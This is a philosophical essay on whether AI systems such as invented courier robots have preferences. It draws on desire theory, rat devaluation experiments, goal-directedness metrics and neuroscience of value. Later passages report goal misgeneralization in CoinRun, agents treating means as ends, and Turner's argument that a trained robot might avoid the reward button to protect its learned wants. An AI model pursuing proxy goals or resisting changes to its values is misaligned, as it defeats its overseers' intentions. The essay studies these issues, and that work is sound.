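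The alternative is to treat no aim as final, and to let the courier change whichever one fits worst with the rest. People seem to do something closer to this. But coherence is easy to achieve. The courier could delete all its aims but one, and a Radioman who cared only about radios would be perfectly coherent. Something has to hold the other aims in place while each is tested against them. In people, reward and frustration help to do this, and nobody chooses what they find rewarding or frustrating. So a fixed standard deep in the system can't by itself disqualify an optimizer from having preferences, unless it disqualifies us too. It probably matters more how many independent concerns bear on a revision, and the courier with the complaints has two.

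The conditions may be typical of desire in adult humans without being necessary for desire in general. A newborn that wants to be warm has hardly had time to reconcile that desire with anything else. Butlin is answering Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case for desires in language agents, and they would want a reason for the extra conditions that doesn't depend on a conclusion about whether machines have desires. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, gives some independent support for the emphasis on coherence, arguing that engineers who want to make AI agents will have to give them capacities directed at consistency and unity of purpose. But a system could have such capacities now without having acquired each of its desires through them.

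Radioman also resembles someone with a compulsion. Philosophers who think that satisfied desires make a life go better often count only "genuine" desires, to exclude compulsions. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* argues that several existing ways of distinguishing genuine desires handle examples badly. It offers two new theories, and both suggest that if AI systems can have desires at all, they can have genuine ones. If so, machines that can have desires could also have whatever separates us from Radioman.

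### Pleasure in the thought of it

Smithies thinks that what Radioman lacks is a feeling. He takes no pleasure in the thought of turning on a radio.

Treating desire as a disposition to feel pleasure requires care. Galen Strawson suggested that desiring something is primarily linked to being pleased if it comes about. Smithies replies with the example of Charlotte, who wants to see an obscure sport called bossaball again but isn't disposed to be pleased on learning that she will. Her desire lasts only as long as she doesn't know whether she will ever see it again, and she would lose interest if she came to believe either that she would or that she wouldn't.

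Smithies's own theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when one imagines it, or displeasure when one imagines its absence. Helena, in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, enjoys imagining that Demetrius loves her, even though it pains her that he doesn't. The pleasure has to be in the thing imagined. If a man got a pleasant feeling in his toes whenever he thought of rain, he wouldn't thereby want rain. The theory extends naturally to preference because a stronger desire means more pleasure. Someone prefers tea to coffee if she is disposed to take more pleasure in the thought of tea.

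The theory explains how we know what we want. You can find out whether you want another glass of wine by imagining having one and noticing how you feel, whereas other people have to ask you or watch what you do. The theory also covers desires that never lead to action. Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and incapable of any behaviour but care a great deal about whether the sun comes out. David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain feels just like ours but has quite different effects. In Smithies's version, the madman keeps his hand over a flame because the pain motivates him to prolong it, though surely he wants it to stop.

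The madman is a living counterpart of the reversed courier, which supposedly always picks the route it wants least. Behaviour and simplicity can't rule out that reading, but feelings could, because if the chooser had them, there would be a fact about which outcome it finds pleasant, whatever it does.

Experiments on rats show that motivation and pleasure can occur separately. When the neuroscientist Kent Berridge raised rats' dopamine levels, they ran faster towards sugary food but licked their lips no more often while eating it. Some even moved towards food that seemed to disgust them. Rats depleted of dopamine could starve unless someone fed them, but they still showed the usual signs of enjoying sugar. Berridge calls the first case "wanting" without "liking" and the second "liking" without "wanting". Smithies thinks the eager rats are more likely in Radioman's position, driven to eat something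 they don't want.

The strongest objection is that people can prefer things without feeling anything about them. The easier case is a depressed woman Smithies calls Barbara, who is too numb to enjoy a game on the television in a bar but asks the bartender to leave it on in case she starts to. Smithies says she is still disposed to feel pleasure, but her depression masks the disposition, just as careful packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. A harder case is Fred Feldman's Kantian, who does his duty for its own sake and takes no pleasure in doing it or in the thought of doing it. Smithies accepts that the Kantian has no desire to do his duty, and says he acts on his belief that it is right.

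This is defensible as a claim about desire, since people do say "I don't want to, but I must", but it doesn't carry over to preference. The Kantian ranks keeping a promise above breaking it and acts accordingly, which is all Hausman's definition requires. The same goes for David Chalmers's Vulcans, imaginary beings who are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. According to Smithies, a Vulcan who gave up gardening for number theory, and would do it again, has no desires, but it would be strange to say that she has no preference between the two.

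In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers distinguishes desires that involve feeling from goal states, and complains that many philosophers conflate the two. He also thinks pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all our decisions, so humans are presumably very unlike Vulcans, who feel neither. But if the two kinds of state are distinct, a machine could have goal states without having desires that involve feeling.

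In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin sets aside the question of consciousness and asks which states in a machine could play the part of feeling good or bad. Such a state must pick out something present or imagined and motivate a response that amounts to a judgment on it, such as pursuing or avoiding it. He tentatively adds that the state should feed into further thinking instead of triggering an action directly. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that rates possible future positions is therefore a candidate. The values that a Q-learning system gives to its available actions are less promising because they come at the end of the evaluation, and Butlin compares them to feelings of motivation.

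The planning courier's scores look more like the second kind, because once it has them, it only has to pick the option with the highest score. There is reason to doubt that the trained courier's rewards felt good during training. Butlin points out that in a simple network the reward arrives after the choice and adjusts the connections, so it doesn't affect how the network processed the input that earned it.

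### Giving a damn

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about language, and thought that a reader with no stake in anything couldn't properly understand an ordinary story. Computers now discuss stories fluently, though they may still not care, so a good deal of competence with language evidently doesn't depend on caring. Haugeland's remark is a weak argument about preference until we know what giving a damn involves. If it means having feelings, the Kantian and the Vulcans are again counterexamples.

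Another answer is that things matter only to a system that has to keep itself going. *Desire homuncularism* develops a version of this from a suggestion Dennett made late in his career, under the influence of the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Dennett came to think that a real mind must consist of parts that themselves care in simpler ways. Deacon starts with processes that run themselves down, as a flame does when it burns through its fuel. If two such processes slow each other, both last longer, and the pair maintains itself through the activity of its parts. A rock, by contrast, lasts only by passively resisting change. Deacon argues that more and more elaborate purposes can develop in nature from such self-maintaining pairs.

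*Desire homuncularism* gives two reasons for thinking that complex desires must be made of simpler ones. The first concerns integration. A company that replaces an employee goes on pursuing profit exactly as before, but a volunteer club's goals shift when it gains a member, because they are a compromise among what the members want. The planning courier is like the company, since a mechanic could replace its motors, wheels and processor without changing the formula. The second reason is that a goal made of many others depends on more facts about the world. Someone can fool a company that pursues only profit by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, but to fool the club they would have to deceive each member about something different. On this view, AlphaGo has a rich model of Go but only a minimal concern with winning. The philosopher Keith Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively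 bankrupt".

On this view, a machine with the right organization would qualify. Adding a term for battery charge to the courier's formula wouldn't be enough. The courier would then protect its battery, but the charge would be one more number in the sum, and none of the courier's parts would be maintaining itself.

Groups are a difficult case for this theory. Guala's hiring committee passes the test of integration better than any courier does, since a new member may well change which candidate it prefers. Yet few people would say that the committee itself, rather than its members, has anything at stake. *Desire homuncularism* leaves open whether clubs and nations have moral status.

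A more serious objection is that we have preferences about what will happen after we die. Suppose a dying woman prefers that her letters go to a library rather than into the fire. The outcome can't help keep her alive, and she won't be there to enjoy it. The hedonic theory can explain her preference, because she can take pleasure now in imagining the letters on a shelf. But if preferring required that one's own survival be at stake, she would have no preference about the letters, which is absurd.

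Defenders of the self-maintenance view can answer that their view concerns what desires are made of, not what they are about. Her wish for the letters may have grown out of simpler attachments, and these out of the needs of a living body. This is a fair answer, but it makes the requirement harder to justify. If a preference can be wholly about things that make no difference to the creature that has it, it is unclear why the preference must have developed from self-maintenance. Butlin makes a similar point about feelings. Animals have good and bad experiences connected with events outside themselves, such as reproduction, and a system that isn't alive could copy the internal processes behind those experiences. If experience depends on those internal processes, a system doesn't have to be alive to have it.

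### Do the couriers care about the soup?

On all of these views, the table courier has no preferences. It doesn't satisfy even the loosest reading of Hausman's definition, because it stores a winner for each menu and contains no ranking that could influence anything.

The planning courier has a ranking that guides its choices. If evaluation requires only that, the courier prefers Medium. It falls short on almost all of the thicker views. It can't judge its own aims, its designers fixed its formula without any process for fitting it together with other concerns, and we have no reason to suppose that it enjoys the thought of an unspilled bowl. It could lose every part and still have the same objective. On the appearance view, it seems to have a weaker claim to preferences than a rat does, but whether it really does depends on how much we require of an appearance.

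The trained courier would meet Hausman's definition only if its network ranks the routes, rather than having just learned which one to take. A single reward signal shaped everything the courier does, and Butlin thinks this kind of shaping is one of the processes that make human desires cohere. But the courier learned only one task, from one table of figures, so it had no other aims for this one to cohere with.

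## Does the choice change when the outcome's value changes?

Suppose tree roots crack the paving on Medium, raising the risk of a spill there from 5% to 15%. Someone enters the new figure in the planning courier's memory, and also gives it to the trained courier's network if that network takes risk as an input. Medium's score drops from −7 to −9, below Short's −8, so the planning courier switches to Short. The table courier keeps taking Medium. The trained courier could do either, because its designers trained it only on a risk of 5%.

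The couriers now choose differently. On the revealed-preference view, the table courier still has a preference, because a ranking that puts Medium first at every level of risk fits all its choices. Someone who thinks preferences are dispositions sensitive to an option's drawbacks will say instead that the table courier never preferred fast, safe deliveries. Psychologists have run similar tests on rats for more than forty years.

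### Rats and spoiled food

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing to get the food, or it may only have formed a habit of pressing whenever it is near the lever. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a test to distinguish the two, now known as outcome devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. Rats first learn to press the lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, the rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

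The last step matters because a rat that received the spoiled pellets could learn from them that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Without them, the rat will press less than other rats only if it knows that pressing produces pellets and combines that knowledge with its new distaste for them. After moderate training, rats do press less for spoiled food than for food they still like.

For the couriers, the closest parallel is a change in how much a spill matters. Suppose the kitchen replaces soup with sandwiches, and the designers cut the penalty for risk from 0.2 to 0 overnight. The scores become −4 for Short, −6 for Medium and −9 for Long, so the planning courier takes Short the next morning without trying it first.

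Cracked paving changes what a route leads to, but not how bad a spill is. Psychologists also have a test for this kind of change, called contingency degradation, in which experimenters rearrange things so that responding prevents the reward (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*). A chooser that acts for the sake of an outcome should respond both when the outcome's value changes and when its actions lead to different outcomes.

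### When practice removes the effect

Adams also found that long training can make rats insensitive to devaluation. They keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want, and psychologists call this a habit.

The rats still know that the food is bad. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports on rats that had received amphetamine, which speeds up habit formation. Rats whose food had been spoiled pressed the lever as readily as the others but visited the food tray significantly less. It would be odd to say that they pressed because they preferred to have the food. A revealed-preference theorist could say that they preferred pressing itself, just as the table courier prefers Medium at any risk.

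It is far from clear how much practice makes rats insensitive to a change in the outcome's value. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained three groups of rats for two, eight or sixteen days. Only the eight-day group pressed less for devalued food, so insensitivity can come both before and after sensitivity. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions and still pressed less if they had just had some, although individuals varied. But in *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, nausea produced no significant drop in pressing in any of three groups after extended training. Different methods of devaluation may account for some of the disagreement.

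The effect of long training has been even harder to produce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 volunteers to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and some for three, and then let them eat their fill of one snack. The three-day group was less sensitive to the drop in that snack's value. Five experiments by de Wit and colleagues, two of which repeated Tricomi's task, all failed to show an effect of long training.

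In one of the five experiments, 74 students used foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had six practice trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that they would get no more shocks there. If long practice had created a habit, the students with 99 trials should have been more likely to keep pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist, but they were not.

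*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* later reported that longer training on a mobile app game did make people less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely to stay sensitive, even though they had practised more and earned more rewards. Molinero and colleagues then found that contingency degradation, the other standard test, failed to detect habits in people.

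These results suggest applying the test to a particular action at a particular time. A rat that fails it at the lever may pass it at the food tray, and may have passed it at the lever a week earlier. The table courier's failure is more telling, because none of its other behaviour depends on the risk.

### Predicted outcomes and stored values

In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained these findings by distinguishing two ways of choosing. A model-based chooser predicts the outcomes of each action and evaluates them. A model-free chooser learns a value for each action from past rewards and chooses by those values, without predicting outcomes.

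*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a simulated version of the rats' task in which food is worth 1 at first and −1 after the simulated rat learns to associate it with poison. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. A model-based rat predicts that pressing the lever will lead to food worth −1, so it stops at once. A model-free rat has a stored value of about 1 for pressing, and this value doesn't change when the rat learns away from the lever to associate the food with poison.

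If the lever still delivered food, each spoiled pellet would lower the stored value until the rat stopped pressing, much as the Q-learning courier stopped fetching lids only after two unrewarded trips. In a test without food, the stored value falls only because no food arrives, and it falls just as quickly in rats whose food is still good. The two groups therefore press equally often.

On Daw, Niv and Dayan's account, the brain uses both a model and stored values, and relies on whichever is less uncertain. Early in training, the model makes better use of limited experience. With practice, the stored values become accurate, but looking several steps ahead still introduces errors, so the brain comes to rely on the stored values. In the account simulated in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off*, the brain instead weighs the accuracy of looking ahead against the time it takes.

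This explanation may not fit people well. In an exploratory analysis of the app's players, model-free learning was associated with sensitivity to devaluation, the opposite of what we would expect from the theory. Model-based learning was not associated with either sensitivity or habit.

The distinction is still useful because it shows how an animal could fail the devaluation test and still have preferences. David Spurrett takes preferences to represent the expected values of states and actions. On that view, a rat with a stored value for pressing prefers to press, but it doesn't press for the sake of the food. What the preference is for then matters to anyone who, like Dietrich and List's followers, infers preferences from the best theory of a system.

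### Would it act differently in a different world?

*Discovering Agents* uses a similar idea to define agents in general. Roughly, an agent is anything that would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. A profit-maximizing firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a valve might, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

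The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it has only a 75% chance of going the way it chooses and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

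and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenters move the cheese to the left nine times out of ten, and give the mouse enough trials to find this out. Left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that wants cheese should switch. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice makes it slide the wrong way 75% of the time. If both things change at once, it should go right again.

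A further test separates what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. If it keeps adjusting, it has some other interest in where it stands.

This definition handles the rock well. It also avoids a problem with the compression approach of Orseau and colleagues, which can't shorten the description of a system that makes a single choice between two actions. But the procedure is guaranteed to find the right agents only under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and learn about every relevant change. It could miss a person who doesn't adapt because nobody told her about the ice, even though she is still an agent.

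Another difficulty is deciding which facts describe how the world works and which belong to the current situation. The planning courier's program stays the same when the risk on Medium changes. If we treat the risk figure as another observation, the courier is following one fixed rule that maps figures to routes, but if we treat it as describing how the courier's actions affect the world, the courier has adapted. *Discovering Agents* acknowledges that its classifications depend on which variables the observer includes. Under either treatment, though, the planning courier's choice depends on the risk and the table courier's doesn't.

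### Scoring the fit of a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that one can describe the same mouse with or without the variables that *Discovering Agents* uses to represent changes in the world, and that its procedure finds an agent only when the description includes them. They replace the yes-or-no answer with a score for how well a given goal predicts what a system does.

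Their method starts with a goal, such as getting the cheese. For every possible level of success, it constructs the most random behaviour that reaches that level, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how competent it is. The observer then picks whichever of these predictions fits best and compares it with the assumption that every action is equally likely:

score = average log probability under the goal − average log probability under random choice

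Suppose a mouse knows which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, the first term is −0.50 and the second is −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

On a day when all three routes are open and the risk on Medium is still 5%, each courier scores about 1.10 with the designers' formula as the goal. This is the maximum for a choice among three options, and each courier reaches it because it always takes the best route. At a risk of 15%, the planning courier still scores 1.10 because it switches to Short.

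The table courier scores 0.41 even though its route, Medium, is now tied with Long for the worst. The best prediction of its choice comes from assuming that it is trying to do as badly as possible, which gives Medium a probability of one half instead of one third. MacDermott and colleagues knew that a system that always does badly could score as highly as one that always does well. They regard the score as measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident, but suggest that one could make it negative for systems that do worse than chance, which would give the table courier −0.41. The courier was never trying to protect the soup, and it isn't trying to ruin it now.

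The score also depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues scored the best possible behaviour on a small grid with a cliff, and the score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 as they enlarged the target from one square to four. It fell because many more ways of moving would reach a large target, so reaching it is weaker evidence of an aim.

The score's main limitation for our question is that it covers only circumstances in which someone has observed the system. At a risk of 5%, it can't distinguish the table courier from the planning courier. MacDermott and colleagues suggest one could also calculate the score after deliberately changing the environment, which would combine their approach with that of *Discovering Agents*.

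Later work has tried to separate goals from skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks of different heights. Random choices would give a tower 10 units high, and its abilities would allow 30. If it builds one of 20, it scores 0.5, because 20 is halfway between the two. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it does the best it can. This helps in tests of adaptation, where goals and skill are often confused. A system may fail to switch because it can't work out the new best option.

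Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their counterexamples are weak. In one, a mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes, and they suggest that its random movement would then look like pursuit of the black hole. But if every movement has the same result, MacDermott and colleagues' score is 0, which seems right.

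Their better argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or food that it can eat immediately. To find out, one would have to replace the cheese with something else, delay the meal and so on. There is always another distinction left to test, so no finite set of tests will identify a goal completely. But we can still learn about the mouse from these tests, and not only about the observer, since a mouse that ignores mozzarella but runs to cheddar differs from one that runs to both.

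### The moved coin

In some artificial systems, two possible goals have led to the same behaviour until circumstances changed. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but usually went past the coin to the end of the level.

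The network had kept its skill, unlike a player that gets stuck or dies. To make this difference precise, Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' method for distinguishing agents from devices to policies in a small maze. One policy kept going to the goal's old location, adapting its route to get there, and its probability of being an agent was over 99.9%. Another policy had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere, and its probability was only about 7%.

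The CoinRun player might have wanted to go right, but there were still other possible descriptions, such as that it was heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, the experimenters made the wall permeable, and the character went through it all 114 times it got there. However, the system's value function, the part that estimated future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. If a system's desires are in its value function, as Pober's theory implies, this system wanted to be at the wall even though its policy moved it past.

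When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the player was much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the player to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a system that generalized correctly after it continued to learn on the changed levels without rewards.

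*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to prevent such failures by training players on the levels where they fall furthest short of the best possible result. It also checks whether players with low scores are competently pursuing another goal. In a game where keys open chests, for example, no test level had more than three chests within reach, so a player that carried more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

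*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tests whether trained players have orderly preferences among things they have never had to choose between. Brown and Young trained 108 players in mazes, some to find one object, such as a red cross or a black ring, and others to find two in succession. They then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each player reached first. They scored each object using three quarters of the pairs, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time.

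This is striking because nothing in the training required the choices between new objects to fit a ranking. The rankings also reflected the players' training histories. Players trained on a second object still tended to favour features of the first, and reversing the order could change which objects they chose.

But the direction of generalization is hard to guess in advance. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had trained a player to find a yellow line, and when they offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, matching colour over shape. We can't tell from the trained courier's task alone which features of Medium its network has come to rely on.

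### Adapting on the spot or after retraining

If a heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. *Discovering Agents* therefore says that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that the thermostat and the process that created it together are one. It treats most reinforcement learning policies the same way, since they would change only if someone retrained them.

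On this account, the table courier and its designers together form an agent, which would respond to the cracked paving by recalculating the scores and changing Medium to Short in the relevant rows. This is unsurprising, because the designers are people who want the soup to arrive safely. If we credited the table courier with their adaptability, we would also have to credit a road sign with the adaptability of the council that would repaint it after a diversion.

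The case of the trained courier is less clear. If its designers added the new risk to the scoring program and resumed training, the network would eventually learn to take Short without anyone having to judge that route. The network, the scoring program and the learning procedure would then adapt as a whole, which is a good reason to say that the whole has a goal. But the finished network will keep making the old choice if that is all it has learned.

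Rats fall in between, because they may not adapt immediately but don't need a designer to retrain them. In the amphetamine experiment, some rats that had at first ignored devaluation began to press the lever less once it delivered the devalued food again. The standard devaluation test excludes this kind of learning to find out what guides the rat at the time of the test. It would be too strict as a test of whether the rat has preferences at all, because an animal that stops seeking a food after two bad meals is adjusting to what it likes.

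A network that no longer learns can also adapt if it receives information about the change as an input, just as the planning courier adapts to cracked paving without anyone rewriting its program. This depends on whether the system uses the new information to choose, which a frozen network may or may not do.

### How much robustness is enough?

No chooser adapts to everything, so if having preferences required perfect adaptation, nobody would have any. People overlook changes, misunderstand them and act out of habit. The planning courier adapts to any change in minutes or risk, but it would take Short through a flood that ruined its motors, because its formula doesn't cover damage.

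A test is informative only if a chooser with the supposed preference would do something different, and very small changes don't meet that condition. If the risk on Medium rises from 5% to 8%, its score falls to −7.6 but it is still the best route, so the table courier and the planning courier both take it. Medium stays ahead of Short until the risk reaches 10%, when the two routes tie. A dispatcher who tried a dozen figures below 10% might conclude that the table courier was weighing the danger.

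Even many such tests can't rule out a machine like Block's, which has a stored response for every case. The variety of the changes also matters. The CoinRun player coped with thousands of arrangements of monsters and obstacles, which showed that it was good at reaching the end of the level. None of those arrangements tested whether it was trying to get the coin, and the experimenters learned more about that from a single change in the coin's position.

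No general threshold separates a preference from a choice rule. A system's preference for an outcome can be robust over a certain range of changes, and knowing that range helps us identify what the preference is for. If a courier robot changes its choice when the risk of a spill changes, but not when flooding threatens its motors, it has a preference about spills and none about its motors.

### Robust in bringing about what?

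A system can reliably bring about an outcome without preferring it. The planning courier wears down its tyres on every route, whatever the figures for delay and risk. To show whether tyre wear affects its choice, a test would have to vary how much each route wears the tyres. If Short became rough enough to destroy them and the courier still took it whenever it scored highest, the courier would be neither seeking tyre wear nor avoiding it.

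An outcome sometimes affects a choice only as a means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may hate them and eat them for her health. In either case, she could choose them just as reliably at home, in restaurants and on holiday. How an assistant should help her depends on her reason, because if she eats vegetables only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. If she switches as soon as it finds some, she was eating vegetables only as a means to health.

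Marklund and colleagues describe a simple environment in which an agent must pass through an unpleasant state to reach a very good one. If its learned reward function gives the unpleasant state even a little credit for leading to the good one, the agent may stay in the unpleasant state forever, which is the worst possible result for the person it serves. They show that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this mistake.

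Suppose the trained courier switches to Short when the risk on Medium rises to 15%. It may be weighing delay against risk as its designers intended, or it may have learned to avoid any route with unfamiliar figures. To find out which, an engineer could try a risk of 8%, which is also unfamiliar but leaves Medium with the best score. If the courier still switches to Short, it isn't following the designers' formula.

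## Is the objective in the running system or only in its making?

An engineer who tests the trained courier on enough combinations of delay and risk may find that it always takes the route that scores best on the designers' formula. The network could do this by computing something like the formula, or by relying on many separate habits that happen to agree with it. The courier itself contains the objective only in the first case. In general, an objective could be in any of four places.

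| Where the objective could be | Example | At work during deliveries? |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' specification | The formula in the notes of the table courier's designers | No |
| The training signal | The program that scored the trained courier's choices | No, because the designers deleted it |
| A learned estimate of value | The Q-learning courier's figure of 3 for fetching a lid | Yes |
| A representation of the goal, used to compare options or plan | The planning courier's formula | Yes |

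A running system may also contain no objective, as with the table courier. Long before anyone could search a trained network for its goals, neuroscientists were arguing about which of these descriptions fits the brain.

### Cells that follow the value of juice

Economists have suggested since the eighteenth century that people work out how much each option is worth to them and compare the results. WashU Medicine dates the first concrete evidence of such calculations in the brain to 2006, when Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad described neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes.

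They recorded single neurons while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts, and inferred an exchange rate between the juices from the choices. In Harvard's (2007) example, one portion of grape juice is worth three of apple. A monkey with this exchange rate chooses one portion of grape over two of apple, but four of apple over one of grape. When offered one of grape or three of apple, it is about equally likely to choose either.

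Padoa-Schioppa and Assad could then look for cells whose activity followed value rather than flavour or volume. Some cells followed the value of one of the juices on offer, and others the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. A cell of the second kind should respond about equally when the monkey takes one portion of grape or three of apple. These cells' responses did not depend on which juice was on the left or which movement the monkey made to choose it.

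In 2007 the two researchers reported that some of the cells respond to a juice in the same way whatever the alternative is. Choices based on fixed values can't be circular, so these cells could explain why the monkeys' preferences were transitive, whereas a ranking inferred from the choices only describes that pattern.

### Could a brain choose without values?

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that neurons in this brain region represent value, meaning a single number for what something is worth, on a scale that covers food, effort and time. They accept that the brain may calculate such numbers when it needs to, but deny that it normally chooses this way.

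Their first reason is that many other things vary with value. An animal pays more attention to a better juice and moves more vigorously to get it, so a cell whose activity varies with attention or vigour will seem to track value.

A cell may also just identify the juice. Suppose each cell fires at a different rate for each of three juices, and the ranking of those rates is random. By chance, one cell in six will fire most for the best juice and least for the worst, and another one in six will do the reverse. Hayden and Niv point out that the orbitofrontal cortex contains cells of both kinds, and that most of its cells show no relationship with value. This explanation is less convincing when the amounts vary as well, since a cell that only identified apple juice should not fire more for four portions than for two, unless it responded to each combination of juice and amount as a separate item.

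Other evidence suggests that the cells compare options instead of valuing each one. In a 1999 experiment, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think most studies support this relative response, despite the 2007 result. A relative response already contains the outcome of a comparison, so the brain can't use it as the input to that comparison.

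They propose a stricter test. If cells represent amounts of value, their response to two offers of 0.05 millilitres together should resemble their response to a single offer of 0.10 millilitres, even if the animal has never seen that combination. They knew of no experiment that had tried this.

Hayden and Niv also describe how a brain could learn to choose well without valuing its options. In an actor-critic system, the actor stores only a tendency to take each action, which grows when the action brings more reward than the critic predicted. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but its tendencies no longer show how the other three compare. The critic doesn't store this comparison either, because it rates the whole situation and not each action.

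In an experiment that fits this picture, human volunteers learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When later offered the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to choose the losing one. A chooser that compared expected winnings would have chosen the winning one. The volunteers' choice makes sense if they had learned to favour one option within each pair and carried that tendency into the new choice.

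### Interfering with the cells

Experimenters can go beyond correlation by changing the cells' activity and observing what the animal chooses. According to WashU Medicine, stimulating these neurons shifted monkeys' choices in predictable ways. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation disrupted monkeys' comparison of juices without altering the values of the offers. In principle, a change in value moves the point at which the animal is indifferent between the juices, while a poorer comparison makes its choices near that point less consistent.

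In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) used light to switch off cells in a similar part of the mouse brain. The mice's exchange rates between juices changed erratically, and their choices became more variable.

But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found no such effect when experimenters switched off a different part of the area. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of lesions and inactivation as conflicting. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals don't need the area for simple choices among things whose value they have directly experienced. They favour the view that the area represents the structure of a task and uses this to predict outcomes, including their value.

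These experiments make it hard to argue that the orbitofrontal cortex only reflects choices made elsewhere. They don't refute Hayden and Niv, because stimulating cells that stored a tendency to choose apple juice could also shift choices towards apple juice. An older finding, described in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, is more telling. Some cells respond to an odour that signals a certain juice, and they respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. A cell that only identified the juice should keep responding as before, although one that tracked attention might respond less.

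The evidence therefore suggests that something guides an animal's choices and changes with what the animal wants, but it doesn't show whether this is a value on a common scale. An animal could prefer one juice to another by comparing the two directly, without such a scale.

### Does reward become the goal?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes a network's tendencies during training but need not be what those tendencies aim at. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens the processing that led to the tidying. If the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it should try to press the button itself, because training has never strengthened a decision that aimed at the button.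 If it already wants to put rubbish away, it even has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it could change what it wants.

Turner argues that although training selects networks that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, a network that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. The CoinRun player that ran past the moved coin had learned to pursue something that accompanied reward in training. Evolution likewise selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but that isn't what people care about most.

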